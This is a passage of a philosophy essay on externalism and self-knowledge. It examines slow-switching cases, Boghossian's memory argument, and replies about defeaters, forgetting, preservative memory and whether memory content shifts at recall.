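Mulnix thinks externalists can keep only a poor substitute for self-knowledge. She objects that Burge's account is too strong, because it leaves no room for error, and too weak, because it does not guarantee that a person has a belief rather than some other attitude. The first objection seems unfair, since her counterexamples include judgments about beliefs and fears, and Burge did not claim that those judgments are infallible.

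Her other objection is better. If self-knowledge is a separate state from the thought it is about, it needs some justification. Introspection gives Sally the same evidence on both planets, so it cannot show her which thought she is having. Many philosophers also hold that whatever justifies a belief must be available to the thinker. This view is also called internalism, but it is about justification rather than content. Mulnix thinks it is very hard to combine with externalism about content, except in a weak form that leaves people's self-knowledge open to defeat.

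Boghossian used an example to show why people find internalism about justification attractive. Sam has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance, but he has no reason to believe that he has it and some scientific evidence that he does not. The power leads him to believe that the President is in New York, although all the news reports place the President in Washington. The reports are a hoax and Sam is right, but his belief seems irrational.

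Unlike Sam, Sally has no evidence that she is wrong about her present thought. Sanford Goldberg argued in 1999 that if someone told her about the switches, she would recognize two interpretations of her words "I am thinking that water is wet" and have no way to choose between them, so she would not know the content of her thought. Brueckner replied that she would lack only comparative knowledge. She can use Burge's argument to work out that her judgment is true on either interpretation, but this leaves open whether she knows what she thinks.

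Goldberg raised a more general worry in 2006. Some externalists defend self-knowledge only by saying that switches are not ordinarily relevant, so they have to admit that people would lose their self-knowledge if switches became relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Jessica Brown's 2004 book among the works that take this approach. Descartes, by contrast, thought that he could know what he was thinking even if a demon was deceiving him about everything else. Goldberg thought that these externalists gave up too much, and he tried to follow Burge in defending a kind of self-knowledge that skeptical possibilities cannot take away. Falvey, Owens and Gibbons are better able to answer his worry, because they argue that people can know their thoughts even when the twin thoughts are relevant. Brown has also questioned whether a relevant switch would destroy self-knowledge.

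Gary Ebbs argued that nobody can coherently use the skeptical argument against himself. Anyone who does must accept that if he is on Earth, his sentence "water is wet" expresses the thought that water is wet. But he also claims not to know by reflection alone what thought the sentence expresses, so he cannot know what he has accepted. Brueckner replied that such a person can still see that the conditional is true, whatever "water" means in his language. Ebbs and Brueckner then debated cases in which other words, such as "Earth", also change their meaning. Even if Ebbs is right, someone who knows about Sally's travels can still use the argument to show that she lacks self-knowledge.

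Parent (2015), in *Externalism and "knowing what" one thinks*, argues that accounts like Burge's show at best that Sally knows she is thinking that "water is wet". This may not be the same as knowing what she is thinking, which is the knowledge that slow switching seemed to threaten. Similarly, if a reliable friend tells me that a certain Hungarian sentence is true, I know that it is true without knowing what it means.

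Parent's own solution is that whether someone knows what a thing is depends on their purpose. A guest at a party may know who someone is well enough to introduce her, but not well enough to find her in a telephone directory. If Sally's purpose is to tell water thoughts from twater thoughts, she does not know what she is thinking without empirical investigation. If she only wants to give a skeptic an example of something she knows for certain, her self-verifying judgment is enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Externalism and Self-Knowledge*, David Braun thinks purposes affect only when it is appropriate to say that someone knows what a thing is, not whether the statement is true.

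Sally rarely needs to tell the two thoughts apart for ordinary purposes. She can reason, make plans and order a drink without doing so, and in this respect she understands her thought much better than I understand the Hungarian sentence. But Parent concedes the case his opponents care most about, in which the purpose is to tell a thought from its twin.

### A ten-year example

Suppose that a man from Earth unknowingly moves to Twin Earth and later moves back, each time staying long enough for the local concept of water to replace his old one. Every year for ten years, a friend asks him whether his concept of water has changed since the previous year. He always says no, and each time he also judges, "I am thinking that water is wet." His concept changes shortly before the fourth and eighth questions.

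| Question | Concept he now has | His answer that nothing has changed | His judgment about his present thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Water | True each time | True each time |
| 4 | Twater | False | True |
| 5 to 7 | Twater | True each time | True each time |
| 8 | Water | False | True |
| 9 and 10 | Water | True each time | True each time |

His answers about change are right eight times out of ten, but wrong both times there is a change to report. His score depends entirely on how often his concept changes. The same answers would all have been right if he had stayed on Earth, and all wrong if his concept had changed every year. His judgments about his present thoughts would have been right every time in all these cases.

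A counterfactual reliabilist can distinguish the two. If his concept had changed before the fifth question, he would still have said no. Such a change is a relevant alternative because he is at risk of being switched. He therefore does not know that his concept has stayed the same, even in the eight years when he is right.

Process reliabilists have more difficulty. Eight of his ten answers about change are true, so they seem to come from a reliable process. If we count both kinds of judgment as products of a single process, introspection, the score rises to eighteen out of twenty, which makes his failures even harder to see. If we count only his answers in the years when his concept changed, the score falls to zero out of two. This is an instance of the generality problem. We can describe the process behind any belief more or less broadly, and its reliability depends on the description.

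A process reliabilist can deal with the example by adding Goldman's requirement that a person be able to discriminate between relevant alternatives. She should then agree with the counterfactual reliabilist that the man knows what he is thinking each year but never knows whether his concept has changed. Someone who has always lived in stable surroundings and is in no danger of being switched may know that her concept has stayed the same. She would know this because of her surroundings, since she is no better than the man at detecting a change.

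## Boghossian's memory argument of 1989, premise by premise

Burge had conceded that Sally might later be unable to say whether she had been thinking about water or twater. Boghossian used this concession against him in *Content and Self-Knowledge*, in what philosophers call the memory argument. The argument does not rely on any theory about which alternatives a person must rule out, so someone who rejects the discrimination argument still has to answer it.

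Suppose Sally has always lived on Earth, and at twenty she judges that she is thinking that water is wet. According to Burge, she knows this. She then moves to Twin Earth without knowing it, and by thirty her concept of water has been replaced by the concept of twater. At thirty she does not seem to know what she was thinking at twenty. She can make self-verifying judgments only about her present thoughts. To find out what she was thinking at twenty, she would have to discover where she was living then and how long she had been there.

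Boghossian found this mysterious because he considered it a platitude that if someone knows something, and later remembers everything she knew at the time, then she still knows it. So if Sally no longer knows what she was thinking, either she has forgotten or she never knew. Boghossian ruled out forgetting and concluded that her judgment at twenty, though bound to be true, was not knowledge.

Ludlow put the argument into numbered steps in 1995, and Kraay and many others discuss it in that form. Applied to Sally, it runs:

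1. If Sally forgot nothing, then what she knew at twenty she still knows at thirty.
2. Sally forgot nothing.
3. At thirty, she does not know that she was thinking at twenty that water is wet.
4. So at twenty, she did not know that she was thinking that water is wet.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so Burge's defenders have to reject at least one of them.

People forget their thoughts for many reasons unrelated to externalism, so Boghossian stipulated that Sally's memory had not failed. If she had forgotten, as most people forget what they were thinking at breakfast a year ago, her ignorance at thirty would not be evidence of what she knew at twenty. He also saw no reason why thoughts whose content depends on the thinker's surroundings should be easy to know but hard to remember.

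Boghossian regarded the problem as a paradox, in which apparently acceptable premises lead to a conclusion he did not accept, that people are ignorant of their own minds. He hoped that solving it would show how self-knowledge is possible. Gallegos (2015), in *Why Privileged Self-Knowledge and Content Externalism Are Compatible*, complains that most replies to Boghossian's work on slow switching find a faulty step in his reasoning but do not explain how it is possible to know one's own mind.

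If the memory argument works, it affects more people than the discrimination argument does. Boghossian's example is someone who has moved back and forth several times, but the reasoning seems to apply equally to a first move. At twenty, Sally was in the same position as someone who would never leave Earth, unless moves years ahead could already count against her. If she did not know what she was thinking then, it is hard to see how anyone does. Warfield's reply that only people who undergo switches lose their self-knowledge is therefore less help here. Jackman points out that even a conclusion limited to those people would matter, because it would mean that, contrary to what Descartes supposed, people do not necessarily know the contents of their own thoughts.

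### Losing knowledge without forgetting

Brueckner (1997), in *Externalism and memory*, and Burge (1998) rejected the premise that a person who forgets nothing still knows everything she once knew. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates their objection with a driver who knows that there is a barn in the area and then enters a county full of barn façades. He has forgotten nothing, but he may no longer know that there is a barn in the area, even if he still believes it and is right. Epistemologists call a circumstance that takes away knowledge in this way a defeater.

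The example is not quite parallel to Sally's case, because "the area" is a different place once the driver has crossed the county line, so what he fails to know now is not what he knew before. A closer example is about the past. Suppose a woman saw a barn on Tuesday. On Wednesday, a trustworthy friend mistakenly tells her that every barn on that road is a façade. She remembers what she saw as well as she did before, but it is doubtful that she still knows she saw a barn.

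Nobody has told Sally anything misleading, so a defeater in her case would have to work without her noticing, as the façades do. This seems possible too. Suppose the woman moves to a town where a drug in the water gives most people false memories of barns. By luck she never drinks any, and she still remembers the barn she saw on Tuesday. She may not know that she saw it, since she could so easily have had a false memory instead.

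The argument can't be repaired by stipulating that Sally, at thirty, meets every condition for knowing by memory what she thought at twenty. Brueckner answered that this is inconsistent with her having undergone a switch, because the switch is itself a defeater. Even if he was wrong, the repair would fail, because if Sally met every condition for knowing what she had thought, she would know it, and the third premise would be false.

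Whether a switch is a defeater depends on where Sally's memory gets its content. We can apply the tracking test that Falvey and Owens used for present thoughts, and ask what she would believe at thirty if she had been thinking about twater at twenty. If a memory keeps the content of the original thought, she would believe that she had been thinking about twater, so her belief would follow the facts and the switch would not defeat it. But if a memory gets its content from her present surroundings, she would believe that she had been thinking about twater whichever thought she had actually had, so she does not know what she was thinking.

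Brueckner's answer also has a drawback. If having undergone a switch is enough to defeat Sally's knowledge of her past thoughts, it should defeat her knowledge of a thought she had a minute ago. She might still know her present thought, because her judgment about it contains the thought, but she would stop knowing what she was thinking almost as soon as she had thought it. Boghossian had said that knowing a thought just after having it was the central case of self-knowledge, so Brueckner would have to deny that central case to anyone who undergoes switches.

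Brueckner went further and argued that a person can remember something without knowing it. In his example, as Kraay reports it, someone loses the concept of chicory in one switch and regains it in another. She then says, "I remember that I was thinking that chicory is bitter." This is true, and Brueckner was prepared to call it a memory. But if she is unaware of the switches, she does not know what she was thinking, because the possibility that she was thinking about twicory, chicory's counterpart on Twin Earth, is a relevant alternative. If she has learned about the switches but not which planet she is on, she still does not know, because she is not justified in believing that she was thinking about chicory. Bernecker also argued in 2010 that remembering does not require knowing.

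If they are right, Boghossian's platitude is false even in his own wording, which requires the person to remember everything she knew, while Ludlow's requires only that she has forgotten nothing. Kraay is unconvinced by the chicory example. The woman has the right concept only because she happened to be switched back, and Kraay thinks Brueckner cannot distinguish her memory from a statement about the past that is true by luck. Brueckner admitted that the causal link between the thought and the later statement was unusual, and perhaps not good enough for memory. The objection is fair, but the example of the woman who saw the barn on Tuesday does not depend on such luck.

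### Whether Sally has forgotten

In the same paper, Brueckner attacked the premise that Sally forgot nothing. On the replacement reading, Sally at thirty no longer has the concept of water, so she describes her earlier thought using the concept of twater and gets wrong something she used to get right. Brueckner counted this as forgetting, and so thought it unfair of Boghossian to stipulate that she had not forgotten. Michael Tye took a similar view in 1998.

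Kraay replies that not every failure of memory is forgetting. If a surgeon botches a lobotomy and the patient loses most of his memories, we would not say that he had merely forgotten them. Kraay adds that people blame each other for forgetting things, but less so when memory fails for reasons beyond a person's control. Sally's memory fails because of where she has lived, so on this view she has not forgotten anything.

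Kraay's distinction saves the second premise but makes the first false. The patient has forgotten nothing, in Kraay's sense, but he plainly no longer knows much of what he used to know. So it is false that people who forget nothing keep all their knowledge. We could instead count every failure of memory as forgetting. The first premise would then be more plausible, apart from the problem of defeaters, but the second would be false, because Sally's memory has failed. The argument works only if "forget" has the same meaning in both premises, and neither meaning makes both true. Nagasawa (2005), in *Externalism and the memory argument*, likewise accuses Boghossian of equivocating about forgetting.

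Ludlow, who accepts replacement, eventually rejected the first premise for a related reason. At thirty, Sally no longer has the concept of water, so she cannot know that she was thinking about water, but losing a concept is not the same as forgetting. Kraay agrees that this answers the argument but finds it unacceptable because it implies that nobody could remember a thought after losing one of its concepts.

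Replacement, the reading Boghossian adopted, therefore makes his stipulation hard to defend. If Sally's old concept disappears, then her thoughts about water were easy to know at the time and impossible to remember after the move. Losing the concept is enough to prevent her from having those thoughts again, even if they are not unusually hard to store. Richardson objects in *Slow Switching And The Psychology Of Memory* that Boghossian and his critics have all overlooked scientific work on memory, and tries to use that work to answer the argument.

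### What Sally no longer knows

The remaining premise is that at thirty Sally does not know what she was thinking at twenty. The dispute is about second-order thoughts, which are thoughts about one's own thoughts, so the memory that matters is Sally's memory that she was *thinking* that water is wet. Kraay points out that philosophers often test the premise with the wrong kind of memory. Ludlow, for example, imagined someone who learns that water is wet and later, after a switch, recalls that twater is wet. He asked why the later memory should be any less reliable, since twater is wet too. But if Sally now recalls that she was thinking that twater is wet, she is wrong even though twater is wet, because at twenty she had never had a thought about twater.

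So the third premise is true if the new concept has replaced the old one and Sally describes her past with the new one. On the addition reading, she still has her concept of water at thirty. Burge argued in 1998 that her memory can preserve the original thought, and that she can then know she was thinking that water is wet. Kraay considers this the best reply to Boghossian. If someone insists that Sally's ignorance is part of the story, Burge answers that her memory must have failed, and so rejects the second premise instead, as Brueckner did.

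But even with both concepts, Sally could not answer the question Burge raised in 1988, whether she had been thinking about water or twater. She might be unable to answer it even if she remembered her thought perfectly, because she would need to tell the thought from its twin. Falvey and Owens call this comparative knowledge and distinguish it from knowledge of content. If we overlook the distinction, her inability to answer can make it seem obvious that she does not know what she was thinking.

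We can restate the argument as an explicit argument about comparative knowledge. At thirty, Sally cannot tell by reflection whether her earlier thought was about water or twater. She has forgotten nothing, so she could not tell at twenty either. Most externalists already concede that people lack this kind of comparative knowledge, so they would accept the conclusion without any argument about memory. Boghossian needs the stronger claim that at thirty Sally does not know the content of her earlier thought at all, and her inability to answer Burge's question does not establish that.

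Boghossian could reply that a memory has little value if its owner cannot say which of two liquids it is about. This is partly right, because Sally may use the wrong one of her two concepts without noticing when she reports her earlier thought, and Burge has to explain why she would use the right one if her memory is working properly. But a person can know what she saw yesterday without being able to tell it from a perfect copy, and Boghossian gives no separate reason to hold her knowledge of what she thought yesterday to a higher standard.

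### Goldberg's argument without memory

Goldberg thought there was something right about the memory argument, and from 1997 onwards he tried to restate it without assumptions about memory. In the resulting argument, Sally has learned of the switches but doesn't know which planet she is on, and she cannot choose between two interpretations of her words "I am thinking that water is wet."

Goldberg's argument rests on a principle about rival interpretations, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the principle of knowing identification:

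*A person does not know the content of her belief or assertion if she recognizes two or more relevant interpretations of it and has nothing to decide between them.*

Ordinary ambiguity is not a counterexample. A man who says he is going to the bank knows that "bank" has two meanings, but he also knows whether he wants to withdraw money or go fishing. Sally can't tell in this way whether she is thinking about water or twater, because both kinds of thought play the same part in her reasoning and plans.

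Brueckner replied that the thinker lacks only comparative knowledge. Goldberg answered that this underestimates how special her situation is, because both interpretations are relevant and she recognizes both. He argued that even someone who thinks people can usually ignore distant possibilities should therefore require her to rule one out. Brueckner published a further rebuttal in 2000.

Goldberg's principle is most plausible if learning about the switches gives Sally a reason to doubt her judgment. The woman whose friend told her that the barns were façades had such a reason, because this made it likely that she had not seen a barn. But what Sally learns does not suggest that her judgment about what she is thinking is false, since it is true on either interpretation. She does learn that there is a question about her thought that she cannot answer. Goldberg can conclude that she does not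 know the thought's content only by assuming that knowing it includes being able to answer that question, which Brueckner denies.

Goldberg acknowledged that his argument does not show that externalism and self-knowledge are entirely incompatible, because it applies only to people who recognize the rival interpretations. In *The Dialectical Context of Boghossian's Memory Argument* (2005), he set out to answer Boghossian's original argument.

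### Can a skeptic state the argument about himself?

Boghossian and Goldberg describe someone else's ignorance. A skeptic who wants to draw a general conclusion has to apply the reasoning to himself, which Ebbs argued in 1996 that nobody can do coherently. If the skeptic accepts externalism and takes seriously the possibility that he has undergone switches, he has to say:

- If I am on Twin Earth, my sentence "water is wet" expresses the thought that twater is wet.
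- If I am on Earth, my sentence "water is wet" expresses the thought that water is wet.
- I cannot know from the armchair which of these thoughts it expresses.

The skeptic's statement about Earth ends with the words "water is wet", so by his own account he does not know what he has said. Ebbs concluded that the skeptic cannot be justified in accepting the statement.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brueckner replied in *Is scepticism about self-knowledge incoherent?* (1997) that the skeptic can see that this statement is true whatever "water" means in his language. Similarly, someone who does not know what a gronk is can still see that "gronks are green" is true in her friend's language if and only if what her friend means by it is the case.

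Ebbs replied in 2001 by describing what he called a weird world. Suppose the skeptic lives among lakes of H2O and his word "water" refers to H2O, but his word "Earth" refers to Twin Earth. His statement about "Earth" then means that if he is on Twin Earth, his sentence expresses a thought about H2O. Externalists hold that this is false, since on Twin Earth the sentence would express a thought about XYZ. To be sure that his statement is true, the skeptic must rule out that he lives in a weird world, and by his own standards he cannot do this without investigating his environment.

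Brueckner then gave the skeptic a dilemma to argue from. Either "water is wet" expresses the thought the skeptic takes it to express, or it does not. If it does, his statement about Earth is true and the original argument stands. If it does not, he has a false belief about what he is thinking, so he lacks self-knowledge anyway. Ebbs objected in 2005 that the skeptic had now admitted that one of his premises might be false, and so could not claim that the original argument was sound. Brueckner replied in 2007 that the skeptic could rely on the dilemma instead. He also suggested that even a self-undermining argument could reduce the assumption of self-knowledge to absurdity.

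The dilemma helps the skeptic only if he is justified in saying that he cannot know which thought his sentence expresses. Ebbs argued that the skeptic says this because the sentence would express different thoughts on Earth and Twin Earth. But that reason depends on the statement about Earth that the skeptic has already admitted might be false. This seems to be Ebbs's strongest point, because the skeptic needs some account of how meaning depends on surroundings before he can raise doubts about what he means.

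Brueckner and Ebbs collected their exchanges in *Debating Self-Knowledge* and added new essays, but they did not reach agreement. Ebbs held that nobody can raise the skeptic's challenge without taking for granted that he can use his words competently, which requires some empirical beliefs about the world. He concluded that the skeptic misunderstands what self-knowledge is. Brueckner still thought that externalism raises a worry, coherent and powerful at least at first sight, about whether people know what their own words express.

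Ebbs's charge is weaker against Boghossian, who never accepted the skeptical conclusion. He can assume he knows what he means by his premises and ask which of them is false.

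## What a memory means after a switch

Sally is thirty and has lived on Twin Earth for years without knowing it. She says, "When I was twenty, I was thinking that water is wet." Whether she is right depends on what "water" means in her report. If it means water, she has described her earlier thought correctly, and Boghossian seems to have no good reason to say that she no longer knows what she was thinking. If it means twater, she is claiming a thought she didn't have at twenty.

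Externalists who write about memory generally agree that surroundings help determine what a memory is about, but they disagree about which surroundings. Some say it is the surroundings in which the person recalls the past, and others say it is those in which she had the original thought. In *A Defense of Presentist Externalism*, De Sá Pereira (2016) calls the first view presentist externalism and the second pastist externalism. He also mentions a futurist version, on which the person's later surroundings matter as well, and lists Jackman among its defenders.

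### Content that shifts at recall

Ludlow defended the first option in 1995 and thought a consistent externalist had to accept it. Kraay quotes him as holding that the content of a memory "is fixed at the time recollection takes place". Ludlow believed that a person's present surroundings determine the contents of her present thoughts. When Sally remembers something, she is having a present thought, so the contents of her memories should change along with everything else she thinks.

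One argument for this view applies Putnam's thought experiment to memory. Oscar remembers skating on a frozen pond. Twin Oscar has a memory that matches it in every inner respect, but Oscar's memory is about water and Twin Oscar's is about twater. Tye argued in 1998 that anyone who finds such cases convincing for thoughts should accept the same conclusion for some memories. This shows that memories depend on surroundings, but Ludlow also needs to show whether the place of the original experience or the place of recall matters. Oscar's case cannot settle this, because he recalls the pond on the same planet where he skated on it. Only a traveller's case could, and philosophers disagree about what a traveller remembers.

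Tye had another argument, which does concern travellers. If someone asked Sally what she meant by "water", he said, she would point to samples of twater, since there is no water around her. She also relies on experts to say what the word applies to, and the experts she can now consult would say twater. De Sá Pereira concludes that this kind of deference is incompatible with the view that Sally's memories are still about water.

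But people defer to particular speakers at particular times. When Sally was twenty, she relied on experts on Earth, and what her memories from that time mean may still depend on those experts. A letter she wrote then about the taste of water did not become about twater when she moved. If the letter is still about water, we need a further reason to think that her memory is now about twater.

In 1998 both Ludlow and Bernecker argued on evolutionary grounds that memories whose contents could not change would have no survival value, because an animal needs information that suits its current surroundings. De Sá Pereira agrees with their conclusion but not with this argument. He imagines an elephant matriarch who remembers where to find H2O in a drought, and points out that her herd could die if her memory came to be about something else.

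Neither version of the argument seems convincing. If someone moved the elephant to Twin Earth, she would walk to the same place whether we said her memory was about water or twater, because that difference in content changes nothing inside her head. Natural selection favors animals for what they do, so it gives us no reason to prefer one description of her memory to the other.

### True memories that become false

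If the content of a memory shifts at recall, an inaccurate memory can replace an accurate one even though nothing has gone wrong in the brain. Suppose Sally says at twenty that as a child she thought water was delicious, and she is right. At thirty, she says the same words. If their content has shifted, she now says that as a child she thought *twater* was delicious, which is false. Hofmann raised this objection in 1995, and Brueckner and Nagasawa later raised versions of it. Hofmann complained that memory would become "an empty, absurd faculty", because people could no longer use it to recall their past thoughts.

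Ludlow replied that no single memory changes from true to false. If we distinguish memories by their contents, Sally had one memory at twenty and has a different one at thirty. This may be the right way to count memories, but it doesn't help Sally, because her new memory is false from the start.

He also replied that Hofmann had assumed the point in dispute, that memory should preserve past contents. Ludlow and Bernecker proposed instead that memory's function is to provide information about the past in terms that fit a person's present surroundings. Bernecker added that passing on the original content may be sufficient for remembering, but is not necessary. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Ludlow imagined someone who learns on Earth that it is possible to drown in water. Once she is on Twin Earth, her memory gives her the belief that it is possible to drown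 in twater, which is just as true and more useful to her there.

Ludlow's example works because both liquids are dangerous. The same reasoning works less well for a memory of a particular event. If Sally fell into a lake when she was ten, she fell into water, and a memory of falling into twater gets this wrong. Kraay objects that such a state is not about the earlier event at all, since it involves neither the concept she used then nor the liquid she fell into. He also asks what it could mean to learn about the past "relative to" present conditions. Sally cannot use her memory to learn how the two planets differ, because they seem exactly the same to her.

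By 1999 Ludlow had conceded Hofmann's objection that a memory like this is literally false. He now said that memories should provide information *relevant* to present conditions, which a false memory can do. For example, Sally's false belief that she once fell into some twater may make her more careful near lakes.

De Sá Pereira accepts that Sally's memories would be false but denies that this is absurd. He distinguishes her thought at twenty from her later memory of it. Moving to Twin Earth cannot change whether the earlier thought was true, but it can make her misremember that thought. People usually misremember because of something that has happened in their brains, but Sally misremembers because her surroundings have changed. He calls this a wide mismemory, and argues that we can explain such errors only if her present surroundings determine the content of her memory.

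He gives an example from his own life. As a child he believed, like most people where he lived, that an "ounce" was a single species of big cat, yellow with black spots. One day he followed the tracks of a puma, which people later caught and called a brown ounce. At college he learned that there is no such species, and that people use the word for both jaguars and pumas. Years later, at a zoo, he pointed to a jaguar and told his son that he had once followed the tracks of that animal, except that it was brown.

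This is a mistake about the past, but it has a simpler explanation. He may have remembered the brown cat correctly and then put it in the wrong species when he described it to his son. Someone who thinks memories keep their original content can accept this explanation, so the example does not favor either view.

It is also unclear how the shifting view helps with the memory argument. Ludlow used it to deny that a person who forgets nothing still knows everything she once knew. Brueckner found this curious. If Sally remembers what she was thinking at twenty, she presumably knows it, and Ludlow should have attacked the premise that she doesn't know it. If she doesn't remember it, it is hard to maintain that she has forgotten nothing.

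### Preservative memory

Burge proposed a different account in 1993, while explaining how people can rely on memory when they reason, and applied it to slow switching in 1998. Preservative memory, as he called it, carries a past thought's content forward unchanged, so that "the memory content is fixed by the content of the thinking that it recalls". When Sally remembers her earlier thought, she thinks the same content again, and a causal chain leading back to the original thought determines what that content is. She does not inspect the earlier thought, work out which liquid it was about and choose a concept to describe it.

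Pronouns work in a similar way. Suppose a woman says, "A man phoned about the roof. He'll call again tomorrow." "He" refers to the man who phoned. The woman doesn't have to identify him a second time, and she may have no idea what he looks like. If she says the first sentence in the kitchen and the second in the garden, where a different man is standing, "he" still refers to the man who phoned, because the pronoun inherits its reference from the earlier phrase. Linguists and philosophers call this anaphora, and Lawlor (2002), in *Memory, Anaphora, and Content Preservation*, uses it to explain preservative memory. Sally's recollection inherits its content from her earlier thought in the same way, even if there is only twater around her when she recalls it.

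Burge's reply to the memory argument left it unclear why Sally would use the right one of her two concepts to recall her thought. The pronoun model fills this gap because it doesn't require her to choose between them. The comparison also suggests why she might know what she was thinking and still be unable to say whether it was about water or twater. Similarly, the woman on the phone knows that the man will call again, although she could not pick him out of a row of men.

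De Sá Pereira describes preservative memory as an extension of Burge's account of present thoughts because, as with present thoughts, Sally's judgment about her past thought contains that thought's content. But it does not give her the same guarantee, since she might seem to remember a thought she never had.

Sally might also describe her past using the wrong concept, which would be like pointing to the man in the garden and saying he had phoned when someone else had. Burge can say that preservative memory works properly only when Sally thinks the old content again, but then she cannot tell by reflection whether hers is working properly.

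Ludlow objected that even if a thought's content stayed frozen in memory, Sally could no longer have that thought, because her new surroundings determine what she can now think. Kraay answers that this begs the question against Burge and Gibbons, who do not believe that present surroundings determine the content of every present thought.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge conceded in 1979 that his thought experiment did not show that the content of every mental state depends on surroundings, so memories might be an exception. But preservative memory does not require an exception, because what Sally remembers still depends on her surroundings when she first had the thought.

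Fernandez (2016) takes a position between Ludlow's and Burge's. He concedes that if externalism is true, there is a sense in which memory does not give people access to the contents of their past thoughts. But he argues that one premise of the memory argument is ambiguous between two notions of content. He draws on two-dimensional semantics, the approach behind Chalmers's account of narrow content. On that account, Sally's thoughts could keep the same narrow content throughout her life, even if their ordinary content changed from water to twater. This would give her access to something about her earlier thought, but not to the fact that it was about water.

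### Why Bernecker changed his mind

Bernecker gave up the shifting view a few years after defending it. In *Memory and externalism* (2004), he held that the content of a memory depends on the person's relations to her past environment, and that neither philosophy nor psychology gives us reason to reject this. He later called the alternatives absurd because they make the truth of a memory depend on the present or the future rather than the past.

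Bernecker's general theory of memory also ties the content of a memory to the past. In *Précis of memory*, Bernecker (2010) argues that remembering requires an appropriate causal connection between a person's present representation and an earlier one with the same or sufficiently similar content. It does not require knowledge or even belief. In a retrospective essay, he says he explains similarity of content by entailment. For example, "Ann and Bob came to dinner" entails "Ann came to dinner", so someone who once had the first thought could later remember the second. "Water is wet" does not entail "twater is wet", so if Sally now thinks that twater is wet, she is not remembering her old thought, even if that thought helped cause the new one.

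Bernecker still disagrees with Burge about what happens to Sally's concepts. According to de Sá Pereira, Bernecker thinks the new concept replaces the old one, so Sally cannot recall her earlier thoughts about water. Bernecker calls this wide forgetting, which is due to changes in a person's surroundings, unlike narrow forgetting, which is due to changes in the brain.

Bernecker used this distinction against a revised version of the memory argument, in which he replaced the claims about what Sally knows with claims about what she can represent. If the revised argument were sound, she could have had a thought at twenty only if she could still remember it later. Like Nagasawa, Bernecker replied that the argument equivocates about forgetting, because Sally has forgotten nothing in the narrow sense but has forgotten her thoughts about water in the wide sense.

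Bernecker argued that unnoticed moves can cause people to lose memories in this way. Goldberg objected in 2011, and Bernecker responded in *Further Thoughts on Memory* (2011). Bernecker and Burge both accept that past surroundings determine the content of a memory, but that claim alone does not imply that Sally loses anything. Bernecker must also assume that she loses her old concept.

Ludlow changed his mind too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that by 2004 he regarded a memory as extended in time, with stages that have different contents. On this account, Sally has a single memory that was first about water and is now about twater. This lets us say that she has kept the same memory, but its present stage still misrepresents what she thought at twenty. Burge had already argued against a view of this kind in 1998.

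### A sentence that supports both readings

Heal's sentence about gin shows how the two views of memory differ. Suppose Sally, at thirty, says, "Water is all I drink now; years ago I drank water with gin." She drank the gin when she lived on Earth, and she has drunk only twater for a long time.

Tye's defenders can use the sentence to support the shifting view. Sally is comparing her present habits with her past ones, which seems to require that she mean the same liquid throughout. If we start from the first "water", which refers to what she drinks now, both words mean twater. But as Heal (1998) pointed out, we can just as easily start from the second, which reports a memory of Earth, and conclude that both mean water.

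Both ways of reasoning assume that the word means the same thing each time, but this assumption cannot tell us what it means. On Burge's account we can reject the assumption. Sally can use her newer concept to talk about the present and her older one to report her memory. The three interpretations have different results:

| Interpretation | First "water" | Second "water" | "Water is all I drink now" | "Years ago I drank water with gin" |
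|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content shifts at recall | Twater | Twater | True | False |
| Heal's reverse reasoning | Water | Water | False | True |
| Preservative memory | Twater | Water | True | True |

Only Burge's interpretation makes both halves true, which counts in its favor if we should interpret people as being right where we can. However, it also makes the two halves about different liquids. Sally probably meant that she still drinks the same thing, only without the gin, but that is false on any interpretation, since she no longer drinks what she used to drink. Because her comparison rests on this mistake, it is not good evidence that her word has only one meaning.

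The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Goldberg's guidelines to give another reason for reading the second "water" as referring to Earth's water. Sally may intend the word to pick out the stuff she mixed with gin many years ago. That description picks out water even if we interpret every word in it as a native of Twin Earth would, because water is what she mixed with gin.

Heal thought the best interpretation might depend on our purposes. She also doubted that Sally's memories change content at all, because she thought a slow switch was unlikely ever to be complete. If someone asks Sally what she means by "water" two or three days after she arrives, she might mention what she bathed in last week, what she skated on last winter, what is in her glass and what comes out of the tap. The first two are water and the last two are twater. Tye expected her to point to samples of twater, but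 people can also explain a word by mentioning things they remember.

As the years pass, more of Sally's examples of water will come from Twin Earth, but she may never stop thinking of the ice she skated on as a child as a good example. Heal concludes that Sally has confused two natural kinds. She is like someone who does not realize that a friend has an identical twin and remembers both women as one person. If Heal is right, the memory argument depends on a complete change of concept that probably never happens. But it may be hard to say exactly what Sally's past and present thoughts are about.

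### What psychology can add

Sally's memory of drinking gin is an episodic memory, a memory of an event she experienced. Her memory that gin is made with juniper is a semantic memory, a memory of a fact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have increasingly adopted this classification from psychology. Richardson's reply to the memory argument, published in *Mind & Language*, includes parts of a theory of what episodic memories represent. In a talk on the same subject, Richardson suggested that this approach could replace attempts to settle the question purely a priori.

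Many psychologists now think that people partly reconstruct the past when they remember it, and that their present interests and expectations affect the result. Frederic Bartlett reported in 1932 that English readers who retold a Native American story, "The War of the Ghosts", left things out and replaced unfamiliar details with familiar ones. Lawlor reports that Christensen and Kornblith used the idea that memory is reconstructive against Burge, who argued that a person who relies on memory in reasoning needs no new justification for doing so. They replied that if memory is reconstructive, relying on it brings in an element of empirical justification.

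These findings don't establish the shifting view. Sally would presumably reconstruct her past using what she has learned on Twin Earth, but someone can get many details wrong and still be remembering the right thing. A man who remembers his grandfather's green boat as blue is still remembering his grandfather's boat, not some other boat that really was blue. The findings are more of a problem for the premise that Sally has forgotten nothing. If people usually lose or alter something when they remember, Boghossian has to imagine someone with an unusually good memory. He could reply that she only needs to have forgotten nothing about one simple thought.

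As de Sá Pereira observes, no psychologist has carried out a slow-switching experiment. Even such an experiment might not settle what Sally's memories are about, because Oscar and Twin Oscar would give the same answers on any test of recall. But psychologists can study whether a trace of an earlier thought survives and helps to cause a later recollection. Burge's account requires this causal connection. If recollections typically lacked it, preservative memory could not explain how people know what they used to think.

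## Undetected equivocation and the a priori knowledge of valid inference

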